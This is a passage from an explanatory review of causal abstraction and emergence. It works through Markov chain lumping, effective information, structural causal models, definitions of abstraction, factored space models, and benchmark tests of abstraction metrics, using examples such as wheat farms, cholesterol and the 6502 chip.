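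| People moving between locations | Number of people at each location | Under suitable conditions, only the numbers affect the next numbers |
| Hopfield network, a simple model of memory | How closely the neurons match each stored pattern | Each neuron's input depends only on these matches |

Each step of the gas model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with a fixed probability. With 40 molecules, there are about 1.1 trillion arrangements but only 41 possible counts of molecules on the left. If 10 molecules are on the left, the one picked comes from the left a quarter of the time, whichever 10 they are. The count therefore has exact laws of its own, and choosing which molecules go on each side gives no extra control over its future.

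The random walk has closed summaries at more than one scale. In a network with two communities of 10 places and three of 20, the walker's current community is a closed summary, and so is the size of that community. For the people moving between locations, who might represent refugees moving between camps, closure makes large simulations need much less computation. The full simulation's computing time grows with the number of people, while the smaller one's depends mainly on the number of locations.

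These results are exact because the models are highly symmetric. The spin result, for example, doesn't cover a lattice in which only neighbours interact, because swapping two distant spins can change the energy. In the network, a community with a few well-connected members would break the condition, since a walker's chance of leaving would depend on where in the community it was. KhudaBukhsh, Auddy and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries*, point out that large random networks tend to have no overall symmetry, so merging agents by symmetry doesn't shrink the model. They instead compare only the agents' local neighbourhoods, which gives approximate closure, and measure the error with the KL divergence.

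Rosas and colleagues also address trivial closure. Suppose part of a system is pure noise. A summary that records only the noise is informationally closed, because neither its own history nor anything else helps to predict it. But it has a single causal state, like the summary that merges everything, so they class both as computationally trivial. They apply the same test to conserved quantities. In a ring of cells that each hold 0 or 1, suppose each cell becomes 1 if the sum of itself and its two neighbours is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each cell counts three times in the new total, so the total never switches between odd and even. A summary that records whether the total is odd or even therefore carries one bit of information about the starting state. If each cell instead adds only one neighbour, every cell counts twice. The total is then always even after the first step, and the summary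 is trivial.

Each example of the method starts from known rules. Applying it to data is harder, and Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that estimating large ε-machines from observations remains a serious obstacle. *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers physics, biology, sociology and computer science, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that a whole has properties its parts lack, and calls the three closures' relation to novelty unclear. This doubt seems fair, but it concerns the word "emergence" more than the usefulness of closed summaries, since a count of molecules has laws of its own even though it is hardly a novel property.

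### Choosing a scale by effective information

A system can have many closed summaries, from the full description down to a single state, and closure does not rank them. In *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) proposed a score for choosing among scales. The score, called *effective information*, is the mutual information between the system's starting state and its state one step later, when the system is set to each possible starting state equally often. If a high-level model scores higher than the low-level model, the system shows *causal emergence*.

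In a system with four states, suppose each of the first three leads to any of those three with probability 1/3, and the fourth always stays where it is. Setting the system to each state a quarter of the time makes all four equally likely at the next step, with an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present state leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state in three cases out of four and none in the fourth, or 1.189 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, about 0.81 bits. Merging the first three states gives a high-level model with two states that never change, and setting it to each state half of the time gives 1 bit of effective information. Effective information rises because merging removes 1.189 bits of noise but reduces the entropy of the next state by only 1 bit.

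This score does not measure closure. Merging states in the lumpable three-state chain lowers the effective information from 0.18 to 0.07 bits, even though the summary is perfectly closed. The score can also rise for a summary that is not closed. Suppose the third of the four states now leads to the fourth with probability 0.1 and to each of the first three with probability 0.3. The chance of leaving the merged group then depends on which state inside it the system is in, so the summary isn't closed. Hoel's method averages over the group, and merging still raises the effective information from 0.73 to 0.89 bits. Choosing by the score alone would then give a high-level model with less noise but unreliable laws.

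One also has to compute the score for each candidate grouping. There are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten, so a complete search quickly becomes impossible as the number of states grows.

A more basic objection concerns how often one sets each state. Treating the two high-level states equally means choosing the merged group half of the time. Spread evenly over the group's members, that gives the low-level states weights of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, instead of 1/4 each. The example compares two descriptions of the system, but it also compares two different experiments. Separating the two changes gives:

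| How often one sets each state | Low-level model | High-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Each low-level state equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each high-level state equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Running the same experiment at both levels gives equal scores, so the rise from 0.81 to 1 bit comes entirely from the new weights. More generally, summarising cannot add information, so a high-level model that correctly describes the same experiment can never score higher than the low-level one. In *Causal emergence*, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) trace the theory's problems to its averaging steps and to its use of a uniform distribution that is not part of the system under study. They add that an instruction to set a high-level state is ambiguous when the low-level states inside it have different effects.

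Hoel had already defended the change of weights in *When the map is better than the territory* (2017). He compares a system to a communication channel, such as a noisy telephone line. Engineers measure a line by its capacity, the most information it can carry with the best choice of signals, and they use codes to approach that limit. Hoel treats a high-level model as a kind of code, so using different weights is part of what the model contributes.

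This is a reasonable defence of a weaker claim. In the four-state example, the low-level system has a capacity of 1 bit, and the high-level model reaches that capacity with equal weights. The high-level model therefore gives an experimenter an easy way to control the system as fully as possible, but no more control than the low-level states allow. So "macro can beat micro" holds only if the low-level model must keep its equal weights.

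Renzo Comolatti and Hoel later reported, in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, that more than a dozen other measures of causal strength can also rise at higher scales, so the effect is less likely to result only from the choice of one formula. But any measure that averages over possible causes needs weights for them, which the system's transition probabilities do not supply.

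In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) treats a system's scales as slices of one larger structure and divides the system's causal workings among them, crediting each scale with what it adds to those below. He no longer looks for a single best scale. *Engineering Emergence* (2025) extends the analysis from one path through the scales to the whole hierarchy of possible groupings. This approach suits systems such as computers, where circuits, machine code and programs can all be worth describing. But it also moves the theory away from the original question of which scale a scientist should use, since it divides credit among many scales without choosing one.

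## When does a summary predict the effects of interventions?

A barometer helps predict rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause rain. Suppose the air pressure is low on half of all days, the needle follows the pressure, and the chance of rain is 0.85 at low pressure and 0.15 at high pressure. Seeing a low needle raises the probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.85, but pushing the needle to "low" leaves it at 0.5 because the needle has no effect on the weather.

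A *structural causal model* lets us calculate both answers. It contains *background variables*, whose values come from outside the model, and a probability distribution over them. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from its causes. Here, the needle equals the pressure, and rain depends on the pressure and a background variable for chance. An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations unchanged. Pushing the needle to "low" replaces the equation that tied it to the pressure, so its position no longer carries any information about rain.

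### Good predictions, wrong effects

A summary can predict the effect of an intervention wrongly when it treats a correlation as causal. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Half of the patients are wealthy. Wealthy patients take the first dose with probability 0.8, and the others take it with probability 0.2. Wealthy patients who took the first dose take the second with probability 0.8, and everyone else takes it with probability 0.2. Wealthy patients who take both doses recover with probability 0.9, and everyone else recovers with probability 0.1.

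Suppose a researcher leaves out wealth and merges the doses into one variable, "treated", meaning the patient took both. Among treated patients, 85.3 percent recover, compared with 10 percent of the others. A high-level model with these two numbers matches every frequency the researcher can observe. But if a hospital gave both doses to everyone, only 50 percent would recover. The model overestimates the effect because 94 percent of the patients who chose to take both doses were wealthy.

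The researcher could keep the same two variables and get the right answers by letting a background variable influence both treatment and recovery, so the abstraction map does not cause the error here. In other cases, the error comes from the map itself, and no choice of equations will correct it.

Total cholesterol is the standard example. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount that researchers once thought it was an important cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some studies found that raising it increased heart disease, while others found the opposite. The total adds together two types of cholesterol, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a patient's risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL:

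| | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Diet B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Both diets set the total to 200, so the question "what happens if we set total cholesterol to 200?" has no single answer. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines (2004) call such an intervention an ambiguous manipulation. The total could still predict risk very well. In a population where everyone has three times as much LDL as HDL, the risk score is always 1.25 times the total. The prediction would fail if a diet changed that ratio.

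In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) describe the *abstract invariance condition*, which lets two low-level values share a high-level value only if they have the same effects on the other high-level variables. Total cholesterol violates this condition. The condition is similar to Kemeny and Snell's for merging the states of a Markov chain, but it applies to interventions on the system.

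### Intervening and summarising in either order

*Causal abstraction* is the relation in which intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening. Rubenstein and colleagues gave an early definition, which they call an *exact transformation*. It uses an abstraction map, τ, and a second map, ω, which takes each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. For every allowed low-level intervention i, the two maps must satisfy

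τ(P_L[i]) = P_H[ω(i)].

Here P_L[i] is the probability distribution over low-level states after the intervention i, and P_H[ω(i)] is the distribution over high-level states after the corresponding high-level intervention ω(i).

Suppose two farms each grow up to 100 tonnes of wheat and send it to two mills. Farm 1 delivers 60 percent of its harvest to mill A and 30 percent to mill B. Farm 2 delivers 20 percent to A and 70 percent to B. Each farm loses the remaining 10 percent on the way. The high-level model has two variables, the total grown and the total delivered, and its equation is delivered = 0.9 × grown.

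We can check the condition by setting the harvests to 80 and 20 tonnes. In the low-level model, mill A receives 48 + 4 = 52 tonnes and mill B receives 24 + 14 = 38, for a total of 90. If we summarise first, the intervention becomes "set the total grown to 100", and the high-level equation also gives 90. With harvests of 20 and 80 tonnes, A receives 28 tonnes and B receives 62, which again adds up to 90. The two calculations also agree if we set the deliveries directly, because that doesn't change the harvests in either model.

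This works because both farms deliver the same share of their wheat. If farm 2 delivered only 60 percent, harvests of 80 and 20 would give 84 tonnes, while harvests of 20 and 80 would give 66. The total grown would then have the same defect as total cholesterol. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for averages. If each of n sources has effects on m destinations that add up to the same number a, the average at the destinations is the average at the sources times an/m, plus any background terms. (Their paper prints the factor as a/m, without the n.)

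The result also depends on which interventions the modeller allows. Setting farm 1's harvest to 80 tonnes still leaves the total anywhere from 80 to 180 tonnes, so this intervention has no counterpart in the high-level model and the modeller has to exclude it.

Rubenstein and colleagues put two further conditions on ω. Every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it can in principle be carried out. And if one low-level intervention adds a step to another, the same must be true of their high-level counterparts. To see why the second condition matters, suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the summary is their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1. Setting X₁ to 0 as well makes the sum 0. If ω translates these interventions as "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", all the probabilities can match. But the second intervention only adds a step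 to the first in the low-level model, while in the high-level model one would have to undo the first to carry out the second.

The same definition covers summaries over time. Suppose that every minute X₁ becomes half the previous value of X₂ plus 3, and X₂ becomes half the previous value of X₁. The values settle at 4 and 2. A high-level model of the final values has the equations Y₁ = Y₂/2 + 3 and Y₂ = Y₁/2, so each variable causes the other. If someone holds X₂ at 0 throughout, X₁ settles at 3, and the high-level model also gives Y₁ = 3 when Y₂ is set to 0. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that the two models agree in this way for a wide class of linear processes whose values settle. A model with a causal loop can therefore exactly summarize a process in which causes always come before their effects.

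### Ruling out empty matches

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two unrelated models can meet the definition of an exact transformation. For example, a model of a thermostat and a model of an election each have only one possible outcome if no interventions are allowed and the background variables have known, fixed values. If τ maps every state of the thermostat to the actual election result, the election model counts as an exact transformation of the thermostat model, and a similar map works in the other direction. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a *uniform transformation*, which requires that for every probability distribution over the low-level background variables, some high-level distribution makes the models match.

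This still leaves the modeller free to pair interventions in odd ways. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are unrelated in another. Suppose also that the first model allows only interventions that set X₁, and the second allows only those that set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, all predictions match, even though X₁ affects X₂ only in the first model.

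In a *τ-abstraction*, τ determines ω, which removes this freedom. To translate a low-level intervention, one takes every combination of low-level values that agrees with it, whether or not the equations allow it, and summarises each with τ. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the high-level intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation. Setting the harvests to 80 and 20 tonnes fixes the total grown at 100 but allows any total delivered, so it translates as "set the total grown to 100". Every high-level state must also summarise at least one low-level state, so that the high-level model contains no possibilities that the low-level model lacks.

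In a τ-abstraction, the modeller can still leave out inconvenient interventions. A *strong abstraction* prevents this by requiring that every possible high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart, and that the match hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

One of Beckers and Halpern's examples summarises an object's mass, velocity and height by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass still allows any pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height, so the intervention translates as doing nothing. But a 1 kg object moving at 1 m/s, 1 m above the ground, has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 joules of potential energy, and setting its mass to 2 kg doubles both. The summary is therefore not a strong abstraction, though it is still a τ-abstraction if the only interventions allowed are doing nothing and setting all three quantities together.

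High-level variables can also overlap. Suppose a summary of a 100 by 100 grid of pixels counts the black pixels in the upper half and, separately, in the left half. If the whole upper half is black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. Setting the upper count can therefore restrict the left count, so this summary isn't a strong abstraction either.

A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable summarises its own group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and they may leave out some low-level variables. The wheat model qualifies, because the total grown depends only on the farms' variables and the total delivered only on the mills'. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful definition in practice. They conjecture that a strong abstraction is always constructive if it meets a few technical conditions.

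The requirement of separate groups makes parts of the high-level model correspond to parts of the system, as does Chalmers's condition for when a system carries out a computation. This restriction on the abstraction map is useful, but it can exclude sensible summaries. For example, kinetic and potential energy both depend on mass, so they cannot form a constructive abstraction of mass, velocity and height.

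### When the match is only approximate

Few scientific models satisfy any of these definitions exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the example of El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. The low-level model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many points on a map. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues (2016) reduced these to one wind variable and one temperature variable, and one value of the temperature variable corresponded to El Niño. The high-level model's predictions were useful but didn't match the low-level outcomes exactly.

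Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the summarised low-level outcome and the high-level model's prediction for a given low-level intervention and setting of the background variables. The user chooses how to measure this distance, including how much weight each variable gets. If the distance is never more than α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error α. When α is 0, this is the same as a τ-abstraction.

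The largest error can be misleading if it comes from a very unusual intervention. Somebody could set a room's average temperature to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but this is very unlikely with a heater and fan. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define measures that average the error over the background variables, or over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. Another measure gives the probability that the error reaches some threshold.

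To compare them, suppose farm 1 delivers 90 percent of its wheat and farm 2 delivers 80 percent, while the high-level model assumes 85 percent for both. If someone sets the total grown to 100 tonnes, the error depends on how the harvest divides between the farms:

| How one measures the error | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest error for any division | 5 tonnes |
| Average error, if every division is equally likely | 2.5 tonnes |
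| Chance of an error of at least 4 tonnes, if every division is equally likely | 20 percent |
| Largest error, if the harvests differ by at most 10 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes |

The average is the better guide if you know how people will carry out the intervention, but it is risky otherwise because it can change when the method changes. For example, a trial could measure the average effect of raising total cholesterol with one mixture of diets, but the result would not apply to another mixture. Like Hoel's effective information, the average depends on a choice of weights. The largest error needs no weights, but it still depends on which interventions the modeller allows.

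One can approximate a system before or after summarising it. For a gas, one can first assume that molecules collide without friction (an approximation) and then replace their kinetic energy with temperature (an abstraction). If the approximation comes second and has an error of at most α, the final model's error is also at most α. If it comes first, summarising can increase the error. For example, if a low-level model overestimates the delivery to each of 100 mills by 1 tonne, a summary that adds up the deliveries overestimates the total by 100 tonnes. Beckers and colleagues also show that not every approximate abstraction can be split into these two steps.

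Other definitions don't require the map to be accurate. An *α-abstraction*, as defined in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), can use any map from the relevant low-level variables that covers all the high-level ones. A separate error measure assesses how well the two models agree. This definition is flexible, but an α-abstraction is not guaranteed to predict the effects of interventions.

### Building a high-level model from data

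The definitions so far compare two models that somebody has already written down. Xia and Bareinboim's *Neural Causal Abstractions* deals with the more common situation in which a researcher has low-level data but doesn't know the true low-level model. Their method has three main steps:

1. Sort the low-level variables into clusters. In a study of restaurant meals and body mass index, the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein could form one cluster. The dish and the body mass index would each have their own, and the researcher could leave out the restaurant. The clusters must not form a causal loop.
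2. Merge values within each cluster. Calories are 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein, so 5 grams of carbohydrate and 5 grams of protein both become 20 calories.
3. Fit a structural causal model to the new variables. Neural networks serve as the equations, and the researcher supplies a diagram of which variables may affect each other.

The diagram is necessary because observations alone generally can't determine what an intervention would do. In the drug example, the same frequencies could come from a drug that helps 85 percent of all patients or from one that helps only the wealthy. Even with a diagram, some effects may be impossible to calculate from the data. Xia and Bareinboim also describe a version for data such as images, in which the program learns how to merge the values.

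They assess the result one query at a time. A query can be about an observation, an intervention, or a *counterfactual*, such as whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. The drug summary that ignores wealth correctly answers every query about observations, but not every query about interventions. A high-level model that answers all three types correctly meets a definition equivalent to constructive abstraction. Assessing queries separately lets a researcher use a partly correct model for the queries it gets right.

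Merging values can still produce an ambiguous intervention. If 100 calories of fat affected body mass differently from 100 calories of protein, "set the meal to 500 calories" would be ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to 200". Xia and Bareinboim (2025) point out that researchers usually assume the abstract invariance condition, because checking it requires the true low-level model. Methods that compress data without regard to causes are likely to violate it.

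Their remedy, called a *projected abstraction*, treats a high-level intervention as a random choice among the low-level interventions it could mean. In their example, two equally common insurance companies sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. The first cheap plan pays 90 percent of claims, and the second pays 10 percent. The first plan makes up 80 percent of the cheap plans company 1 sells, but only 20 percent of those company 2 sells. So "buy a cheap plan" could mean a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance that a claim is paid.

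If we choose among the cheap plans in the proportions each company sells them, the chance of payment is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2. Across both companies, it is 0.5. In the low-level model, the company affects payment only through the plan. The high-level model needs a direct effect of the company on payment, because "cheap" doesn't specify which plan was chosen. The intervention now has a definite effect, but only while the companies keep selling the plans in the same proportions.

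In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn a high-level model directly from low-level measurements, rather than starting with a proposed one. They assume that the low-level causal graph has low rank, which roughly means that many variables affect many others only through a few combinations. They prove that these combinations form a causal abstraction, and study when the data are enough to identify them. If the assumption holds, experts would not need to guess the right variables, but many systems may not have such a simple structure.

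How much a researcher has to infer depends on the system. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which treats causal abstraction using category theory, notes that the low-level model of a neural network is known perfectly. A researcher can therefore intervene on it and compare the two routes directly. In most of science, the low-level model is itself an approximation that nobody can inspect in full.

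### Both levels in one model

All of these methods keep the low-level and high-level variables in separate models. Putting them in a single causal graph causes trouble because a summary is a function of the variables it summarises. Suppose the total delivered is now 0.9 times the total grown, plus an unpredictable amount from other farms. Once we know the total grown, knowing the individual harvests doesn't help us predict deliveries any better. The total doesn't help either if we already know the harvests, because we can calculate it from them. Deliveries still depend on the harvests and the total taken together.

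*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that no causal graph can represent exactly these relations. If the arrows run from the harvests to the total and from the total to deliveries, the graph doesn't show that the total adds no information about deliveries once we know the harvests. If the second arrow runs from the harvests to deliveries instead, the graph doesn't show that the harvests add no information about deliveries once we know the total. Under the standard rules for reading a graph, the two independences together would imply that deliveries are independent of both the harvests and the total.

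A *factored space model* starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors, and treats every variable as a function of them. The *history* of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Farm 1's harvest | Farm 1 |
| Total grown | Farm 1, farm 2 |
| Total delivered | Farm 1, farm 2, other farms |

Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common. One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. For example, the total grown comes before the total delivered. Both definitions apply to summaries as well as low-level variables.

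Learning a fact can change these histories by linking factors. If we learn that two coins landed the same way up, we can infer the result of one from the other, so the history of each coin now includes both. In the wheat example, learning that the total grown is 100 tonnes links the two farms to each other but not to the other farms. The history of the harvests is then the two farms and the history of deliveries is only the other farms, so the harvests and deliveries are independent because their histories don't overlap. If we instead learn both harvests, the total grown is a constant with an empty history, so it is independent of deliveries. The model therefore represents both relations, which no graph could show together.

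Structural independence excludes cases where variables are independent only for particular probabilities. Suppose someone flips two fair coins and records whether they match. The first coin gives no information about the match, but only because the second coin is fair. If the second coin landed heads 51 percent of the time, the first coin would give a little information about the match. The first coin and the match share a factor, the first flip, so they are not structurally independent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent for every choice of probabilities that keeps the factors independent.

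One can also convert any ordinary causal graph whose variables take finitely many values into a factored space model. Each variable gets one factor for each combination of its causes' values. In the earlier example of a boiler and two flats, the boiler has one factor. Each flat has two, one for whether it would be warm with the boiler on and one for the same question with the boiler off. The resulting model has five factors and gives the same independences among the original variables as the graph.

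Garrabrant and colleagues' theory covers independence and the order in which variables are determined, but it doesn't define interventions on a summary, so it doesn't settle what "set total cholesterol to 200" should mean. The factors also need justification beyond the data, because every probability distribution over finitely many outcomes fits a trivial model with a single factor, in which any two variables that can vary have the same history.

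## How can a proposed summary be tested?

The MOS 6502 microprocessor ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors through logic gates to the circuits that add numbers and the registers that store them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a simulation of the chip as if it were a brain. They recorded 3,510 transistors while the chip started up three video games, then applied standard neuroscience analyses to see whether they recovered the organisation that engineers knew.

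The analyses found plenty of structure, but not that organisation. For example, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. They found 1,560 transistors that all three games needed and 186 that only one game needed. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". In fact, each one does a small part of some general operation, such as addition, and has no special connection to any game. The other analyses had similar problems:

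| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The ones shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region of the chip | Regions have rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Registers affect the accumulator, but in one game the accumulator does not affect the registers | The first result is true and the second is false |
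| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Some signals follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The matches are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their experiments were narrow because they could not control which instructions the chip was running. They also say that if someone could propose the right structure, testing it would be reasonably easy. But one would still need to know which test to use.

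### A benchmark with known answers

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, compared possible tests on ten simulated systems. Each system has a high-level model that experts already accept, and the researchers also made versions that they knew to be wrong. Six of the systems are:

| Low-level model | High-level model | One of the broken versions |
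|---|---|---|
| 128 gas particles | Ideal gas law | The law has the wrong exponent for temperature |
| Individual predators and prey | Equations for the two populations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast in the equations |
| Particles diffusing in a box | Heat equation | The equation has a diffusion rate of zero |
| Gene activity in six cells of a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | The map reads the gene in cells that aren't neighbours |
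| Voltages in a small adding circuit | Logic gates | One gate computes "or" in place of "exactly one of the two" |
| Transistors of the 6502 | The chip's instructions | One bit of the accumulator is stuck at 0 |

The other four are a second heat model, a magnet, a simpler logic circuit and a small neural network that ranks numbers.

Méloux and colleagues used these systems to compare more than thirty scores, which fall into four families. Observational scores compare the two models' outputs on ordinary inputs. Functional scores compare how the outputs change when the inputs change. Information-theoretic scores, including one based on the information bottleneck, measure what information the models contain. Causal scores compare the two models after interventions.

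Each score was rescaled to run from 0 for no error to 1 for the largest error. A good score should give at most 0.10 to a valid summary and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. The scores based on causal abstraction, which compare the result of intervening before summarising with the result of intervening after, separated valid from invalid summaries best and worked on the most systems. Many of the others apply only to special cases, such as processes that unfold over time. The information bottleneck score and several functional scores gave large errors even to correct models, because they depend on details of the data unrelated to whether the two levels match.

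This comparison slightly favors the winners because Méloux and colleagues chose the two thresholds after looking at the scores. The thresholds therefore need checking on new systems. They also warn that, on several systems, they used too few samples to judge one functional score, the Sobol index, fairly.

### The causal abstraction error

The score that Méloux and colleagues recommend is the *causal abstraction error*. To see how to calculate it, take the two farms again, with farm 1 delivering 90 percent of its wheat, farm 2 delivering 80 percent, and a high-level model that assumes 85 percent for both:

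1. Draw a high-level intervention at random, such as "set the total grown to 100 tonnes".
2. Carry it to the low level by drawing a low-level state that has this summary, such as harvests of 37 and 63 tonnes.
3. Run both models. The farms deliver 33.3 + 50.4 = 83.7 tonnes, while the high-level model predicts 85.
4. Summarise the low-level result and compare it with the prediction. Here the error is 1.3 tonnes.
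5. Repeat with new interventions and average the errors.

If every division of the harvest is equally likely, the average for this intervention is 2.5 tonnes, as found earlier. In general, each draw can set several variables at once, which helps reveal errors that appear only when variables interact.

One can also draw the harvests at random first, then add them up to get the matching high-level intervention. With enough draws, the same models score zero in both versions. A model with errors can score differently in each, because the versions differ in how often they test particular interventions.

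Méloux and colleagues prove that the total error across a chain of models is at most the sum of the errors between successive models. For example, if a gate-level model of a chip has an error of 0.02 relative to the transistors, and an instruction-level model has an error of 0.03 relative to the gates, then the instruction-level model has an error of at most 0.05 relative to the transistors. The proof requires a particular measure of distance between probability distributions, and the interventions drawn at each level must be compatible with those at the other levels.

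The error can also show where a summary stops being valid. In a thin simulated gas, the ideal gas law predicts pressure with an error of 0.023, compared with 0.014 for the van der Waals equation, which accounts for the particles' size and attraction. As the gas gets denser, the ideal gas law's error rises steadily, while the van der Waals error stays below 0.05 for longer. Above about nine times the starting density, both fail almost completely. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the van der Waals equation is slightly more accurate under most conditions, but in the thin gas this is true only for pressure. The ideal gas law has the smaller error for volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each figure comes from only ten samples, so these small differences may be due to chance.

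### Testing what the summary leaves out

A summary can be wrong about the variables it omits as well as the ones it keeps. A model of a machine that leaves out a switch implies that the switch doesn't affect the outputs the model describes. The *faithfulness test* checks this by setting the omitted variables to random values. The high-level model doesn't include these variables, so its prediction stays the same, and any change in the summarised low-level result counts as an error.

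Méloux and colleagues built six small experiments, each with a flaw that is hard or impossible to see in ordinary runs. They scored the valid and invalid versions 100 times each and used a standard statistical test to check whether the two sets of scores differed.

| Flaw in the summary | What reveals it | Causal abstraction error without the faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| It omits a resource that changes the number of prey | Changing the resource | Misses it |
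| It omits a backup route to the output | Changing two omitted switches | Misses it |
| It gets a middle step wrong, and a later step cancels the mistake | Checking or setting the middle step | Finds it |
| It treats a side effect as a cause | Setting the side effect | Finds it |
| It is wrong about a value that never occurs naturally | Setting a variable to that value | Finds it |
| It treats a cause as a side effect | Setting the cause | Finds it |

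With the faithfulness test, the causal abstraction error found all six flaws. No observational, functional or information-theoretic score did so consistently.

The side-effect experiment shows why ordinary runs are not enough to test a summary. In the real system, an input x sets m to 2x + 1 and separately sets y to 3x + 2. In the wrong model, m causes y through the equation y = 1.5m + 0.5. The two agree for every x. For example, when x is 2, both give m = 5 and y = 8. But if somebody sets m to 9 while x is 2, y stays at 8 in the real system, while the wrong model predicts 14.

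In the backup experiment, the output is on if a middle variable is on, or if exactly one of two switches that the summary omits is on. The switches normally stay off, so this backup route has no effect. Setting the switches at random turns on exactly one of them half the time, which reveals the route whenever the middle variable is off.

The evidence for the faithfulness test comes mainly from the two experiments where it is needed. Most of the ten larger systems have no omitted variables to disturb. Méloux and colleagues name the gene network and the simpler logic circuit as the exceptions, but they also say, in their detailed description of the logic circuit, that it has no omitted variables.

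The modeller must also choose how far to disturb the omitted variables. A large enough disturbance to almost any part of a machine will affect its output, even if that part never varies in normal use. The disturbances should therefore stay within a realistic range if the summary is meant for normal use, and be larger if the modeller wants to know what happens when parts fail.

### How many tests are enough?

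For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell valid from invalid summaries almost every time. There were some exceptions:

- The gas needed more, because its simulated measurements vary a lot from run to run.
- When the researchers added noise to the gene network, the version that starts from high-level interventions needed 25 to 30. The version that starts from low-level interventions took longer.
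- The backup route stayed hidden from scores without a faithfulness test, however many interventions the researchers used.
- For the value that never occurs naturally, adding the faithfulness test made detection slower. The random disturbances sometimes pushed the valid version into the same unusual region, which raised its error and made it look more like the invalid one.

A simple calculation shows what determines the number. Suppose a wrong model gives a wrong answer on a fraction p of tests. The chance that n independent tests all miss the error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5 percent, we need

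n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An error that shows up on 1 percent of tests therefore takes about 300 tests to meet once with 95 percent probability. An error ten times rarer takes about 3,000.

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship on neural networks that rank the numbers in a sequence. Their wrong model ranks the first number highest whenever it is the lowest. This happens with probability 1/ℓ in a sequence of length ℓ, so the rule above predicts about 3ℓ tests. Their own calculation gives about 2.5ℓ, which closely matched the measured numbers for lengths from 2 to 15. Most of the gap comes from the approximation, which is less accurate for short sequences. The exact formula gives about 2.5ℓ at length 3 and 2.8ℓ at length 10. They also measured something slightly different: how many tests it takes for the scores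 of the right and wrong models to differ reliably. The networks grew with the sequences, but the number of tests depended on how rare the error was, not on the network's complexity.

The figure of 30 interventions therefore depends as much on the benchmark's broken models as on the score. Thirty tests have at least a 95 percent chance of catching an error only if it affects at least about 9.5 percent of tests. They have about a 74 percent chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of tests. Someone who needs to rule out rare failures should choose the number of tests based on the rarest error that would matter.

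The fraction p also depends on how one draws the tests. The model that is wrong only when a variable takes a value that never occurs naturally has p = 0 in ordinary runs, so no number of them would reveal the error. If one sets the variable to each of its four possible values equally often, the error shows up in a quarter of the tests.

### Swapping values inside a neural network

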